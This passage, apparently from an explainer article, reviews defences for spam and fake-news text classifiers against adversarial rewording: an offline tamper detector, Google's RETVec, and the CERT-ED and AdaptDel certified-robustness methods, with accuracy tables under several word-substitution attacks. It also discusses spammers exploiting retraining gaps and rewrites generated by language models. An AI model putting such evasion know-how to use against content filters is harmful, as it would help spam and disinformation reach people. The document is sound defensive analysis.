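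The detector is the weakest part. It caught every altered email in its test but also flagged 7% of normal ones. If 100 of 10,000 incoming emails were altered, it would flag all 100, along with about 690 normal emails. It was trained only on TextFooler's output, so it might miss other attacks. It also detects only whether an email has been altered, so each flagged email still has to be correctly classified as spam or legitimate.

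ACAT runs the detector offline, which makes the filter faster. It classified 10,000 emails in 12.6 seconds, compared with 41.7 seconds for a system that checks each email for tampering first. But a rewording that works keeps working until the next training session, and the paper doesn't specify how far apart sessions should be. If the filter retrains weekly, a spammer who finds a good rewording just after a session and sends a million copies a day can send seven million before the filter changes. More frequent training shortens that window but leaves less time to check the new data for poisoning.

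### Reading misspelled words correctly

Google's RETVec defends against misspellings at the vectorizer, the component that turns words into numbers. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that encodes a word's characters, then uses a small network to convert them into a vector of 256 numbers. The developers trained that network to withstand typos and deliberate character edits, so a garbled word should get nearly the same vector as the original. The project's description, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Unveils RETVec* (2023), also lists look-alike letters and digits used as letters among the tricks it handles.

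Google (2023) reports that replacing the previous vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier improved the spam detection rate by 38% and reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%. The change also cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. If those figures are right, this defence needs no extra computing and blocks no extra legitimate email, which is unusual.

The 38% is hard to interpret because Google gives no absolute rates. A detection rate can't go above 100%, so if it rose by 38% of its earlier value, it started at 72% or lower. That can't be Gmail's overall rate, which Google puts at 99.9%. The figure probably describes one classifier, perhaps on mail that other layers had let through. It also measures improvement on the mail Gmail was receiving, not on emails altered to beat RETVec.

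RETVec wouldn't help much against synonyms. A spammer can replace "loan" with "borrower", which is spelled correctly, and a vectorizer that represents "borrower" accurately doesn't prevent that substitution.

### Deleting words at random

The defences so far have no guarantees, so a better attack might undo any of them. Certified robustness means a proof that no attack of a certain kind can change the label. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues get this by deleting words:

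1. Delete each word of the email with a fixed probability, for example 90%.
2. Have a RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on texts with deleted words, classify what is left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and give the email the label with the most votes.
4. Take another 4,000 votes to work out how many edits the label is certain to survive.

If an attacker changes one word, the deletion step removes it in 90% of the votes, and those votes come out as they would have without the attack. If the attacker changes $r$ words, all of them disappear from a share $0.9^r$ of the votes, so the attack can affect at most a share $1 - 0.9^r$. Six changes leave 53% of the votes untouched, which is still a majority, but seven leave only 48%, so at this deletion rate even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that the result will withstand more than six changes.

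In general, if the deletion probability is $p$, the winning label gets at least a share $\mu_1$ of the votes and the runner-up gets at most $\mu_2$, the label is safe for up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. A 90% to 10% vote guarantees four edits. The system estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

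Deleting more words gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the model with less text to classify. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then the number of edits guaranteed not to change the model's prediction for the median test text. SatNews is another collection of unreliable news.

| Deletion rate | Most edits possible | SpamAssassin (228 words on average) | LUN (270 words) | SatNews (385 words) |
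|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 98.0% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 3 | 97.8%, 3 | 98.9%, 3 | 95.6%, 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 97.8%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 | 93.2%, 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 97.8%, 10 | 96.1%, 10 | 92.1%, 8 |
| 99% | 68 | 84.2%, 25 | 86.9%, 19 | 85.8%, 16 |

A filter that sees about 11 words of an average SpamAssassin email is almost as accurate as one that sees the whole message. This is impressive, but it partly reflects how easy the collection is to classify. With about two words left, the filter still got 84% right. Huang and colleagues didn't test the filter on trec07p.

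The defence also did well against actual attacks, which can change more words than the guarantee covers. These are the accuracies on 1,000 texts from each collection, with a 90% deletion rate:

| Attack | SpamAssassin, no defence → CERT-ED | LUN, no defence → CERT-ED | SatNews, no defence → CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 36.2% → 95.5% | 64.6% → 93.9% | 50.7% → 83.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 54.6% → 94.7% | 57.2% → 92.4% | 51.3% → 83.3% |
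| DeepWordBug | 80.2% → 94.3% | 78.5% → 93.3% | 61.4% → 81.8% |

Some of this advantage could come from a time limit. The researchers stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure, and a model that needs 100 votes to answer each query is slow to attack. The 2025 tests allowed two hours and 3,000 queries, which is probably enough for TextFooler on an email of average length. CERT-ED still kept 95.0% accuracy on SpamAssassin under TextFooler, compared with 51.0% for the FreeLB model, so the time limit doesn't seem to explain much of the advantage, at least for spam.

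The main drawback is computing time. Classifying one SpamAssassin email with a guarantee took 3.3 seconds on a data-centre GPU. At that rate, a million emails would take about 38 days. A provider could use 100 votes instead of 5,000, which would take a small fraction of the time, but it would have to give up the guarantee or accept a weaker one.

### How much further did AdaptDel get?

AdaptDel, from 2025, deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. An extended version, AdaptDel+, finds a good deletion rate for each range of text lengths. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ raised the average guarantee from 5.0 edits to 12.4, while clean accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.9%. On LUN, the average guarantee rose from 4.9 edits to 10.7, and clean accuracy fell from 98.2% to 95.1%.

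Huang and colleagues describe improvements of this size as up to 30 orders of magnitude because they count the altered texts that the guarantee covers. Thirty orders of magnitude corresponds to about five more edits, since each extra edit can go almost anywhere in the text and use any of about 50,000 words, which multiplies the count by several million.

Much of the gain also comes from deleting more of each text. The comparison uses a 90% deletion rate for CERT-ED, but at 95% CERT-ED already guaranteed robustness to ten edits for the median text in both collections. Against actual attacks, AdaptDel and CERT-ED did about equally well.

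### Why a guarantee over ten edits doesn't cover a rewrite

Even the shortened version of the altered mortgage email from the first section has eight changed words, so a six-edit guarantee doesn't cover it. A good-word attack that adds 40 words to the bottom of an email uses 40 edits. A language model asked to reword a 228-word email could easily change 150 words. An attack that exceeds the limit may still fail, but the guarantee no longer rules out its success.

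Deleting even more words can't fix this. To guarantee its label against 150 edits, the filter would have to delete more than 99.5% of the words, leaving about one word of the average email. Whatever the method, a filter that guaranteed its labels against 228 edits would have to give every 228-word email the same label, because an attacker can turn any one of them into any other with that many edits.

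For fake news, guaranteeing that a label won't change under even a few edits can be harmful. Two edits turn "The bank sued the union" into "The union sued the bank". If a detector labels an article containing the first sentence as real, and that label is guaranteed for up to six edits, it must also label the second version as real, whichever is true. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change a text's meaning in some tasks, but they expect fake-news detection to depend on broader features of the text. That may hold when a detector recognises an unreliable website by its style, but not when an article is false because of a single altered fact.

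Random deletion may still help against rewrites in practice, since it held up against attacks that weren't limited to six edits. But those attacks all edit the words or characters of an existing text, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 experiments included a language model that rewrites the whole message. Training on restyled articles, as SheepDog does, has more direct evidence against that kind of attack. Sender checks work the same however a spammer words the email.
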